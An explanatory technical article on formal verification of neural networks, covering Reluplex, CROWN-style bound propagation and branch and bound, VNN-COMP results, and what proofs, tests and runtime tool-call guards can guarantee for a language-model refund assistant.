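# Formal verification of neural networks, guaranteed-safe AI, and when tests and runtime invariants are enough

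## What a guarantee can be about: the model, the code around it, or the world

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what behaviour is acceptable. Engineers have long used it on hardware and conventional software, but neural networks have been harder to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a 2026 report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues on an annual contest between verification programs, still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

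What a guarantee covers has become a practical question because companies now connect language models to software that acts. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists sending email, moving money and editing files among the things these models do. A team that ships such a product will want to promise that certain things cannot happen, and that promise can be about the trained model, the code around it, or the world outside the computer. A proof about one of these may establish nothing about the other two. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, makes part of this distinction. It separates an AI model, which turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as user interfaces and content filters.

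### A network as a function, a property as two sets

Mathematically, a trained network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns another list f(x). Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). A common choice is ReLU, the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with this function is either off (output 0) or on (output z). Once training has fixed the weights, we can prove theorems about f as we can about any other function.

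The theorems in question have one shape. Choose a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs; the property is then

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

or in words: for every input in X, the output lies in Y. Take an image classifier that assigns a score to each label and picks the highest. Let X contain every image within a distance ε of one particular photograph, and let Y contain every output in which the correct label outscores all the others. The property is then local robustness: no change to the photograph smaller than ε alters the classifier's answer.

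A counterexample is an allowed input for which the specification fails, and one is enough to refute a property. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example in which f(x) = x, every x within 0.1 of 1 is allowed, and the output is claimed to be at least 1. The claim is false because the input 0.99 is allowed and its output is 0.99.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network, or ordinary software, meets its specification for every allowed input. It returns "holds", "violated" or, in many cases, "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it proves every true property when given enough time. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. For example, suppose a network copies its input into two neurons and outputs their difference, which is always 0. For inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, a verifier that bounds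 each neuron separately obtains the range 0.9 to 1.1 for both. From these ranges alone, it can derive only that the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The property "the output is at most 0.1" is true, but this verifier cannot prove it. If it returns "unknown", it is sound but incomplete.

Papers define "sound" differently, which affects how to read a tool's documentation. Liu and colleagues apply the term only to the verdict "holds" and treat the correctness of "violated" verdicts as part of completeness, so a tool that is sound by their definition can still raise false alarms. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound algorithm to produce only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples.

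The two verdicts also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. The VNN-COMP contest awards 10 points for a correct verdict of either kind and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues require the tool that reports a violation to supply the offending input, and the organisers run the network on that input to see whether the output breaks the specification. No single input can confirm a verdict of "holds". *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that a verifier with a sound design may still contain bugs, and that its soundness is hard to test when no other tool can falsify the property.

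### What a proof, a test and a runtime check establish

A proof covers every input in X, including those nobody thought of, before anyone deploys the system. It does not cover inputs outside X, and its value depends on the quality of its descriptions of f, X and Y.

A test runs the system on chosen inputs. A failed test is a counterexample to the claim that the system always behaves acceptably, while a passed test shows only that it behaved acceptably in that case. Tests can't cover every case because, as Liu and colleagues note, a network's input space is effectively infinite. Testers can draw inputs at random and infer a bound on the probability of failure. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, such statistical guarantees may miss rare events and rest on assumptions about the distribution of inputs that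 may not hold in practice. An attacker violates those assumptions by deliberately searching for inputs that make the system fail.

A runtime check examines an event while the system is operating, then permits, alters or stops it. A single check shows only whether that event was acceptable. But if a program runs the check before every event of a certain kind and stops each one that fails, no event of that kind takes place unless it passes. One can establish this by studying the program alone, without knowing where the events come from. Most of the appeal of putting checks around a model comes from this guarantee. Its weakness is that the check can use only the information available when it runs, and *Science of Safe AI* names the lack of ground truth at run time as the main limit of monitoring. For example, code can compare a sum of money with a limit but cannot determine whether a customer's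 parcel really failed to arrive.

Runtime checks suit safety properties. In the technical sense, a safety property is one whose every violation happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone by what follows. "The program never sends a file to an outside address" is a safety property, since there is a first moment at which a file leaves. "Every customer eventually receives an answer" is not, because at any given moment the answer may still come. The everyday word "safe" is much looser, and the workshop's participants agreed that its meaning depends on context. *What Can Be Enforced?* draws on Schneider's classical result from 2000 that monitors which watch a program's execution enforce safety properties. Because each violation has a first moment, a monitor that recognises the approaching step can halt the program just before it. The paper adds that language-model agents strain the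 assumptions behind this result, including that the monitor judges each condition without error.

Proofs about software that runs indefinitely usually use invariants, which are conditions that hold in every state the system can reach. An invariant is inductive if it holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it. For a counter that starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step, "the counter is even" is an inductive invariant, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. "The counter is never 7" is also an invariant, but it is not inductive, because 5 satisfies it and the next step from 5 leads to 7. The counter never reaches 5, but this doesn't follow from the fact that it is never 7. We can instead prove that the counter is always even, which implies that it is never 7. Induction replaces checking an unlimited number of possible histories with checking the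 starting state and a single arbitrary step.

### Overlays

Here an overlay is library code that wraps calls to a model and checks or modifies its inputs, outputs and requested actions without changing its weights. Developers more often call such code a "guardrail", "guard" or "monitor". The word "overlay" has no standard meaning. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAIS)*, for instance, uses it for sets of security controls that an organisation applies to its AI systems.

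The tool-call guard is the kind that matters most for assurance. A tool is a function that an application offers to a model. The model outputs the function's name and some arguments, and ordinary code then executes the call. A guard checks the call between these two steps. With OpenAI's software kit for building agents, developers can attach guardrails to a tool that can reject a call before the tool runs. The checks can be simple. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python predicates over a call's arguments and the state of the database. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, places a similar check outside the agent's program. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts each request that passes through it and compares it with written policies. These policies can also refer to earlier actions in the same session, for example to keep a running total under a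 budget.

An output validator checks what a model returns before a user or another program receives it. Some validators are plain code, and others use a second model. Some input checks also use a second model. In the worked example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, one model decides whether a user is asking for help with mathematics homework. The second model is also a neural network, so a guarantee that depends on its verdict faces the same difficulty of proving things about networks.

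Constrained output formats act earlier, while the model is producing its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the constraint works. The developer supplies a schema, which the software converts into a grammar. After every token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. OpenAI reported that its model scored 93% on its schema-following benchmark with training alone and 100% with the constraint added. The guarantee has stated exceptions, including when the model refuses or its answer reaches the length limit. It also covers only the form of the answer, so a schema can ensure that a field called "amount" holds a number but not that the number is correct.

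An overlay may or may not be part of "the AI system," depending on where you draw the boundary. *The Singapore Consensus* makes this point about a filter that blocks questions on bioweapons. Anyone who claims that a system is safe should therefore say whether the claim covers the filter.

### Three claims about one refund

A shop runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. The assistant reads customers' messages, looks up orders and can call one tool that moves money, refund(order, amount). The shop has a rule about how much it may pay back on an order, and a refund above that sum is excessive. The case is an ordinary one: AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* teaches its policy language with a refund tool. The shop might make any of these claims:

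- The model never asks for an excessive refund, whatever the prompt.
- No excessive refund passes the overlay.
- No customer is ever overpaid.

The claim about the model has the form x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where X is the set of all possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens, and real conversations run to thousands of tokens. Testing can refute the claim but covers too few prompts to establish it, and a proof would have to reason about the weights. *Science of Safe AI* describes formal bounds on a network's behaviour as attractive, but strong ones as difficult to achieve in practice for large language models.

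The claim about the code covers all possible calls rather than all possible prompts. To check it, one treats the model as a source of arbitrary requests and asks whether any request with an excessive amount can get through. The answer depends on a short piece of conventional software, so it still holds if the model changes or a prompt is malicious. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks every proposed tool call against a policy written in Lean 4, a language that can also be used to prove theorems. The paper tests it with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids; with it, they executed none. The paper also reports that feedback to the agents reduced repeated blocked calls, which implies that the guarded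 agents still proposed forbidden ones. The corresponding claim about the models was therefore false, even though the claim about the code held in these runs.

The claim about the code depends on two conditions. First, every route to the payment function must pass through the check, which security engineers call complete mediation. This condition is easy to miss. OpenAI warns that, in a workflow with several agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final output, and it advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. Second, the trusted base must be correct. The trusted base is everything the guarantee relies on that nobody has proved, which here includes the order records that the check reads, the programming language's runtime and the written rule itself. An overlay that refuses every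 refund would also satisfy the claim, so Sankar and colleagues measured task success too, and found no significant change when the agent received feedback.

A written rule can differ slightly from its intended purpose. AWS states the requirement for its refund tool as "$500 or less", but the policy that follows permits a refund only if the amount is less than 500. Software that enforced this policy without fail would refuse a legitimate refund of exactly $500. *The Singapore Consensus* distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A proof helps with verification, but finding the error in the refund policy requires someone to compare the rule with what the shop wants.

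The claim about the world covers the most. Even when the overlay works perfectly and the rule is right, a customer is still overpaid if the order record shows a price the customer never paid, if the bank executes one instruction twice, or if an employee issues a second refund by hand from another screen. These faults lie outside the model and the overlay, so analysing either would not reveal them. The shop would need other evidence, such as a regular comparison of its ledger with the bank's statements, or a mathematical description of the whole payment process, which the guaranteed-safe AI programme calls a world model. Such a description contains assumptions about banks, employees and records, which the shop can test only by observing the real payment process.

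## Proving a property of a small network with Reluplex

One way to prove that a network sends every input in X to an output in Y is to search for an input in X whose output falls outside Y and show that none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into an algorithm for networks of ReLU neurons. The name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons between input and output, while Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300 neurons. Faster tools now exist, but one can follow Reluplex's steps by hand, and later tools still use many of them.

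### Writing the question as constraints

The paper's small example has one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output y. Neuron A receives x multiplied by 1, neuron B receives x multiplied by −1, and y is the sum of their outputs. If A_in is the number that enters neuron A and A_out the number that leaves it, and likewise for B, these constraints describe the network completely:

- A_in = x
- B_in = −x
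- y = A_out + B_out
- A_out = max(0, A_in)
- B_out = max(0, B_in)

The equations without a "max" are linear, and the simplex method can solve large systems of them. The equations with a "max" are ReLU constraints, which the simplex method cannot handle because ReLU bends at zero.

Suppose we ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. We add 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1 to the list and look for values of the six variables that satisfy everything at once. To verify a property, such as "the output stays below 0.5", we add its negation instead, which here is y ≥ 0.5. The solver reports SAT (satisfiable) if there is a solution, which is a counterexample to the property, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if there is none, which means the property holds.

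Computer scientists call this kind of problem satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT solver combines a program that handles logical choices with one that handles a particular branch of mathematics, here the arithmetic of real numbers. A general-purpose SMT solver can treat a ReLU as a choice: either A_in ≥ 0 and A_out = A_in, or A_in ≤ 0 and A_out = 0. But with n neurons, there are up to 2^n combinations of choices. Katz and colleagues made the ReLU its own type of constraint, so the solver can postpone the choice and often avoid it.

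The Reluplex paper compares Reluplex with four general SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, on eight simple questions about two aircraft-control networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Every question had a solution. Yices and MathSat solved two questions each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi solved three in about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

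### Finding an input by repairing violations

The simplex method gives every variable a current value and a permitted range. It starts with all values at zero and repairs one violation at a time. Each equation defines one variable in terms of the others, so the program can change the others freely and recalculate the defined one. When a defined variable is outside its range, the program rearranges the equation to define a different variable, a step called a pivot, and can then change the out-of-range variable directly. If no other variable in the equation can move in the direction needed to bring it back into range, the constraints have no solution.

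Reluplex lets the ReLU constraints fail for a while too. Once the linear constraints hold, it picks a neuron whose output does not match its input and changes one of the two numbers. This may break a linear constraint, which the simplex steps then repair. For the question about inputs in [0, 1] and outputs in [0.5, 1], the search goes as follows:

| Step | x | A_in | A_out | B_in | B_out | y | Remaining violation |
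|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ A_out + B_out |
| Raise A_out | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A_out ≠ max(0, A_in) |
| Raise A_in | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A_in ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | B_in ≠ −x |
| Lower B_in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

Reluplex keeps each equation exact by adding a variable that records how far the equation is off and must return to zero. The answer is yes, because the input 0.5 gives the output 0.5, as running the network confirms. The search found this input without having to try each neuron's on and off cases separately.

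Katz and colleagues' equations for this network give the absolute value |x|, although they describe its output as always identical to its input. For x = −1, neuron A outputs 0 and neuron B outputs 1, so y is 1. The difference matters for negative inputs but not for inputs between 0 and 1.

### Proving that no such input exists

The property "the output stays below 1.5 for every input between −1 and 1" is true because |x| is at most 1 on this interval. To prove it, we give Reluplex the network together with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5.

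Repairs alone will not settle this example. Suppose the search has reached x = 1, with A_out = 1, B_out = 0.5 and y = 1.5. All the linear constraints hold, but B_in is −1, so B_out should be 0. If the program repairs neuron B by raising B_in to 0.5, x must become −0.5. Neuron A's input is then −0.5 while its output is still 1, so it now needs repair too. Since no solution exists, the program could keep making repairs forever.

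Computing ranges does not prove the property either. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so we learn only that the sum is at most 2. The ranges don't reflect that A and B receive opposite numbers and so cannot both have a large output.

Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and splits the problem into two cases when the count reaches a threshold. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that a threshold of 5 worked well. Here it might split on neuron A:

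- If A is on, then A_in ≥ 0 and x lies between 0 and 1. B_in = −x is then at most 0, so B_out is 0. The output is y = x, which is at most 1 and contradicts y ≥ 1.5.
- If A is off, then A_in ≤ 0 and A_out is 0. Now x lies between −1 and 0, so B_in lies between 0 and 1 and B_out equals it. The output is again at most 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5.

These cases cover every possible value of A_in, so no input violates the property. Two neurons have four on/off combinations, but one split was enough because fixing A also fixed B.

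Katz and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete. In the worst case, it splits on every neuron, leaving problems with only linear constraints, which the simplex method can decide. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but their program used rounded floating-point numbers for speed, and they acknowledge that its soundness is therefore not guaranteed.

### Why the problem is hard in general

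Katz and colleagues also show that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in the class NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if, given the right evidence, one can check a "yes" answer in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is a violating input, and checking it means running the network once.

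The argument for hardness translates a classic NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and one asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not r" becomes 1 − r, and a clause with terms a, b and c becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 otherwise. If there are n clauses, the network adds up their values, and the sum equals n only when every clause is true. A program that quickly answered every question about ReLU networks would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows how to do that.

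The translation must also stop the network's inputs from taking values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. The paper's construction fails to do this. It requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a very small number ε, but x = 0.5 satisfies this requirement because it makes the expression 0. A simple fix, for inputs between 0 and 1, is to require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero, which is true only at 0 and 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in both halves of the original proof and shows that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

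The difficulty comes from the neurons' on/off states. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) makes this point with a different proof that the problem is in NP, in which one guesses the states of the ReLU neurons instead of the input values. Once every neuron's state is known, only linear constraints remain, and known algorithms solve those quickly.

NP-completeness implies that no algorithm is fast on every network and every property, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A particular network may still be easy to verify. Katz and colleagues point out that solvers for other NP-complete problems often perform reasonably well in practice. In the 2025 VNN-COMP contest, three tools solved all of a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification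 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

A single input is enough to refute a property, but no known form of proof is comparably short for every property that holds. A Reluplex proof is the whole tree of cases, each ending in a contradiction, and that tree can be enormous.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

A network with 300 ReLU neurons has 2^300 on/off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. Reluplex reduces the work in several ways.

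Reluplex tries to repair a neuron before splitting on it, so it never splits on a neuron that it can easily repair. It also keeps tightening the range of each variable. It calculates the range of a sum from the ranges of its parts, and if a neuron's input is always positive or always negative within a case, the neuron stays on or off throughout. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the tighter ranges had determined whether each of the others was on or off. For 300 neurons, the search would then go about 30 splits deep and cover at most 2^30 combinations, or roughly a billion.

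A contradiction also rules out every combination that shares the choices made so far. If one appears after 40 choices, it eliminates all 2^260 ways of setting the other neurons. If the program has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that already followed from the first five, it can undo the last three together without trying their alternatives. This technique, called conflict analysis, comes from general SAT and SMT solvers.

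In the paper's most computationally demanding experiment, Reluplex proved one property for 41 networks using 1,522,384 splits, or about 37,000 per network. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47 across the networks. These numbers are large but manageable, though a different network of the same size could need far more splits.

### The aircraft-collision experiments of 2017

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

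Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to that aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs between the tested points remained unchecked.

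In the paper, Reluplex checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on one. In the third, for instance, X contains every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and both are flying fast. Y contains every output in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The times below are totals across networks, converted from seconds, and exclude runs that timed out.

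| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 7.8 hours |
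| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder at least 12,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |
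| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proof | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder at least 36,000 feet away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex proved the property for 130 of the 171 network-property pairs, refuted it for 36 and left 5 undecided. The completed runs took about ten days of computing time in total.

For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already revealed this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the failures in 35 networks were acceptable because the specification was stricter than the engineers needed. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so after an earlier turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

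Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks. For each of five inputs, they checked whether the advice could change if every number in the input moved by at most δ. Larger values of δ usually made the proofs much slower. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. For another, Reluplex proved robustness at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05, so the true limit lies between them. The paper also describes global robustness, which covers all inputs at once. Checking it requires comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons, and Reluplex could do this only for small networks.

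All these theorems concern the advice a network gives. None of them shows that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues propose proving this in future work by combining their method with an existing analysis of the regions where no collision can occur.

### The same benchmark since 2017

The run times above are out of date. Reluplex's successor is the verifier Marabou, which began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex with its own engine for linear constraints, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). In 2019, some of the original researchers used Marabou to check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including those the first paper left out. VNN-COMP adopted this larger set, which has 186 instances.

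In the 2025 contest, the time limit was 116 seconds per instance. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, solved all 186 instances, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved the property in 139 instances and found counterexamples in the other 47. On the first instance in the published list, nnenum took 1.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.5. Marabou was not among the seven ranked tools, so these results do not show how it compares. Part of the gain may come from hardware, since nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and the other two used graphics processors. But the algorithms have also changed, and the leading tools now rely mainly on fast methods for computing bounds, combined with case splits.

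## Proving properties of larger networks with bounds and case splits

Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. The leading tools today use a method called branch and bound. They first compute a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on the allowed inputs. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. If the range is too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into cases and computes a range for each.

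A small network illustrates the steps. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, A and B, which both compute max(0, x). Its output is y = A − B. The two neurons always have equal values, so y is always 0. The property to prove is that y is at most 0.25.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, works from the inputs to the output and computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Here A and B both lie between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on y is the highest A minus the lowest B, which is 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because separate ranges again lose the connection between the two neurons.

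### Straight lines

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps some of the connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is on and its output is exactly z. If u is at most 0, the neuron is off and its output is exactly 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided, and CROWN encloses its bent graph between two lines:

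αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin and is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1.

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. To bound y from above, take the upper line for A and the lower line for B:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 0.5 + (0.5 − α)x.

For x between −1 and 1, the right-hand side has a maximum of 0.5 + |0.5 − α|. CROWN uses a simple rule to set α to 0 or 1, and both choices give a bound of 1, which is no better than the bound from intervals.

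In a deep network, the program works backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. It repeats this layer by layer until it has an expression in only the network's inputs, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c. If each input can move by up to ε from a central value, the largest value of this expression is its value at the centre plus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), which the program can calculate without a search.

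α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a true bound, so the program can improve the slopes by gradient steps and stop whenever it likes without risking a false proof. In the example, the best slope is 0.5, which brings the bound down to 0.5. No other slope does better, so the property is still unproved.

### Splitting

One split at x = 0 finishes the proof, because the bound is 0 in both cases. If x is at least 0, both neurons are on and y = x − x = 0. If x is at most 0, both are off and y = 0 − 0 = 0.

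A program can split either the range of an input or the state of a neuron. In this example the two are the same, but deep inside a network "this neuron is on" is a condition on a complicated function of the inputs, so it doesn't simply cut the input range in half. A bound computed over the whole range would ignore this condition, but β-CROWN includes it when computing the bound.

To see how, take the case where A is on and look for a lower bound on y. A equals x, and if the program has not yet updated B's range, B is at most (x + 1)/2. Therefore y ≥ (x − 1)/2. Over the original range this falls to −1, at x = −1, which does not belong to the case. But since x is at least 0 here, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side, so the inequality remains true:

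y ≥ (x − 1)/2 − βx.

With β = 0.5 the right-hand side is −0.5 for every x. This raises the lower bound from −1 to −0.5, although the program still computes over the whole range. β-CROWN attaches one such multiplier to each split neuron and optimises the multipliers together with the slopes.

Like Reluplex, the method is complete for ReLU networks because it can split every undecided neuron if necessary. But each level of splitting can double the number of cases. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, calls this growth the bottleneck and reduces it by reusing bounds that other verifiers throw away.

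The same example shows why old bounds are worth keeping. With α = 1, the linear bound is y ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x, so y can exceed 0.25 only if x is below 0.5. With α = 0, it is y ≤ 0.5 + 0.5x, so y can exceed 0.25 only if x is above −0.5. Neither bound proves the property alone, but together they show that any counterexample must have x between −0.5 and 0.5. On this smaller range, the upper line for A is 0.5x + 0.25. With a slope of 0.5 for B, the new bound is exactly 0.25, which proves the property without a split.

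Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer cases on a controller-stability benchmark. On a cart-pole control problem, the time fell from 1,602 seconds to 142. On a two-dimensional quadrotor problem, the tool timed out without the improvement and still took about 22 hours with it.

### The 2026 competition

These methods make up most of the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2026, most recently in Lisbon in July 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. An instance is one network, one property and one time limit.

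Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. The competition ranked thirteen tools, up from seven in 2025.

The organisers run all tools on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total no more than six hours. The limit is often a minute or two per instance, such as 100 seconds for many of the image classifiers, but it is only 20 seconds for a set of sentence classifiers. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and each benchmark counts equally towards the final score. The raw count of solved instances is not weighted this way, and almost a third of the regular track's instances come from the sentence benchmark, whose networks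 have only about 4,000 parameters each.

The results of one entrant, SuperSimple, help estimate how much the more elaborate techniques contribute. This deliberately basic tool by Konstantin Kaulen first looks for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any case splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the winner's number, but only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's number. Branch and bound accounts for much of the gap in proofs, but SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, and the designers of some benchmarks had removed the instances that CROWN can prove by itself. On the aircraft networks from the Reluplex paper, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

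This suggests running a gradient search before attempting a proof. The search takes little computation and often finds a fault if there is one. A proof usually needs bounds and case splits, which take more computation.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as some of the 2026 results show:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
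|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators with an attached checker (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins RUL) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

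These benchmarks also differ in their time limits and in how far the inputs may move, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Still, the number of varying inputs should matter. With 5 inputs, a program can cut each range into four and check 1,024 boxes, but with 3,072 inputs, even cutting each range in half gives about 10^925 boxes. More varying inputs also make the linear bounds looser, because the term ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) includes a contribution from every varying input.

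Undecided neurons are the only source of error in the linear bounds of a ReLU network, because a neuron that is certainly on or off has an exact linear formula. When an undecided neuron's input z ranges from l to u, the gap between its two lines at z = 0 is −lu/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 when z ranges from −1 to 1, and 0.25 when z ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Each undecided neuron is also a candidate for a split.

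Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen isolate this effect in the Relusplitter benchmark. They rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided neurons. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it holds.

A claim to have verified a network with 138 million parameters may cover very few of the possible changes to its input. The competition includes a network of that size, the image classifier VGGNet16, but its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixel values. Changing one pixel directly affects only the few first-layer neurons whose window contains it, and most of the others stay decided. A proof about one pixel of one photograph is a real theorem about the network, but it covers a tiny part of what an attacker could do. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns camera movements, and Ladner and colleagues give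 examples of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though it loses some accuracy. Kaulen did this for six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the six were standard-width networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Kaulen trained one to withstand changes of up to 2 in each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, and the other to withstand changes of up to 8. The first classified 83.5% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0% would still be classified correctly after any change of up to 2. The second classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier proved that 35.5% would still be classified correctly after any change of up to 8. Across all six networks, 5% of the runs timed out.

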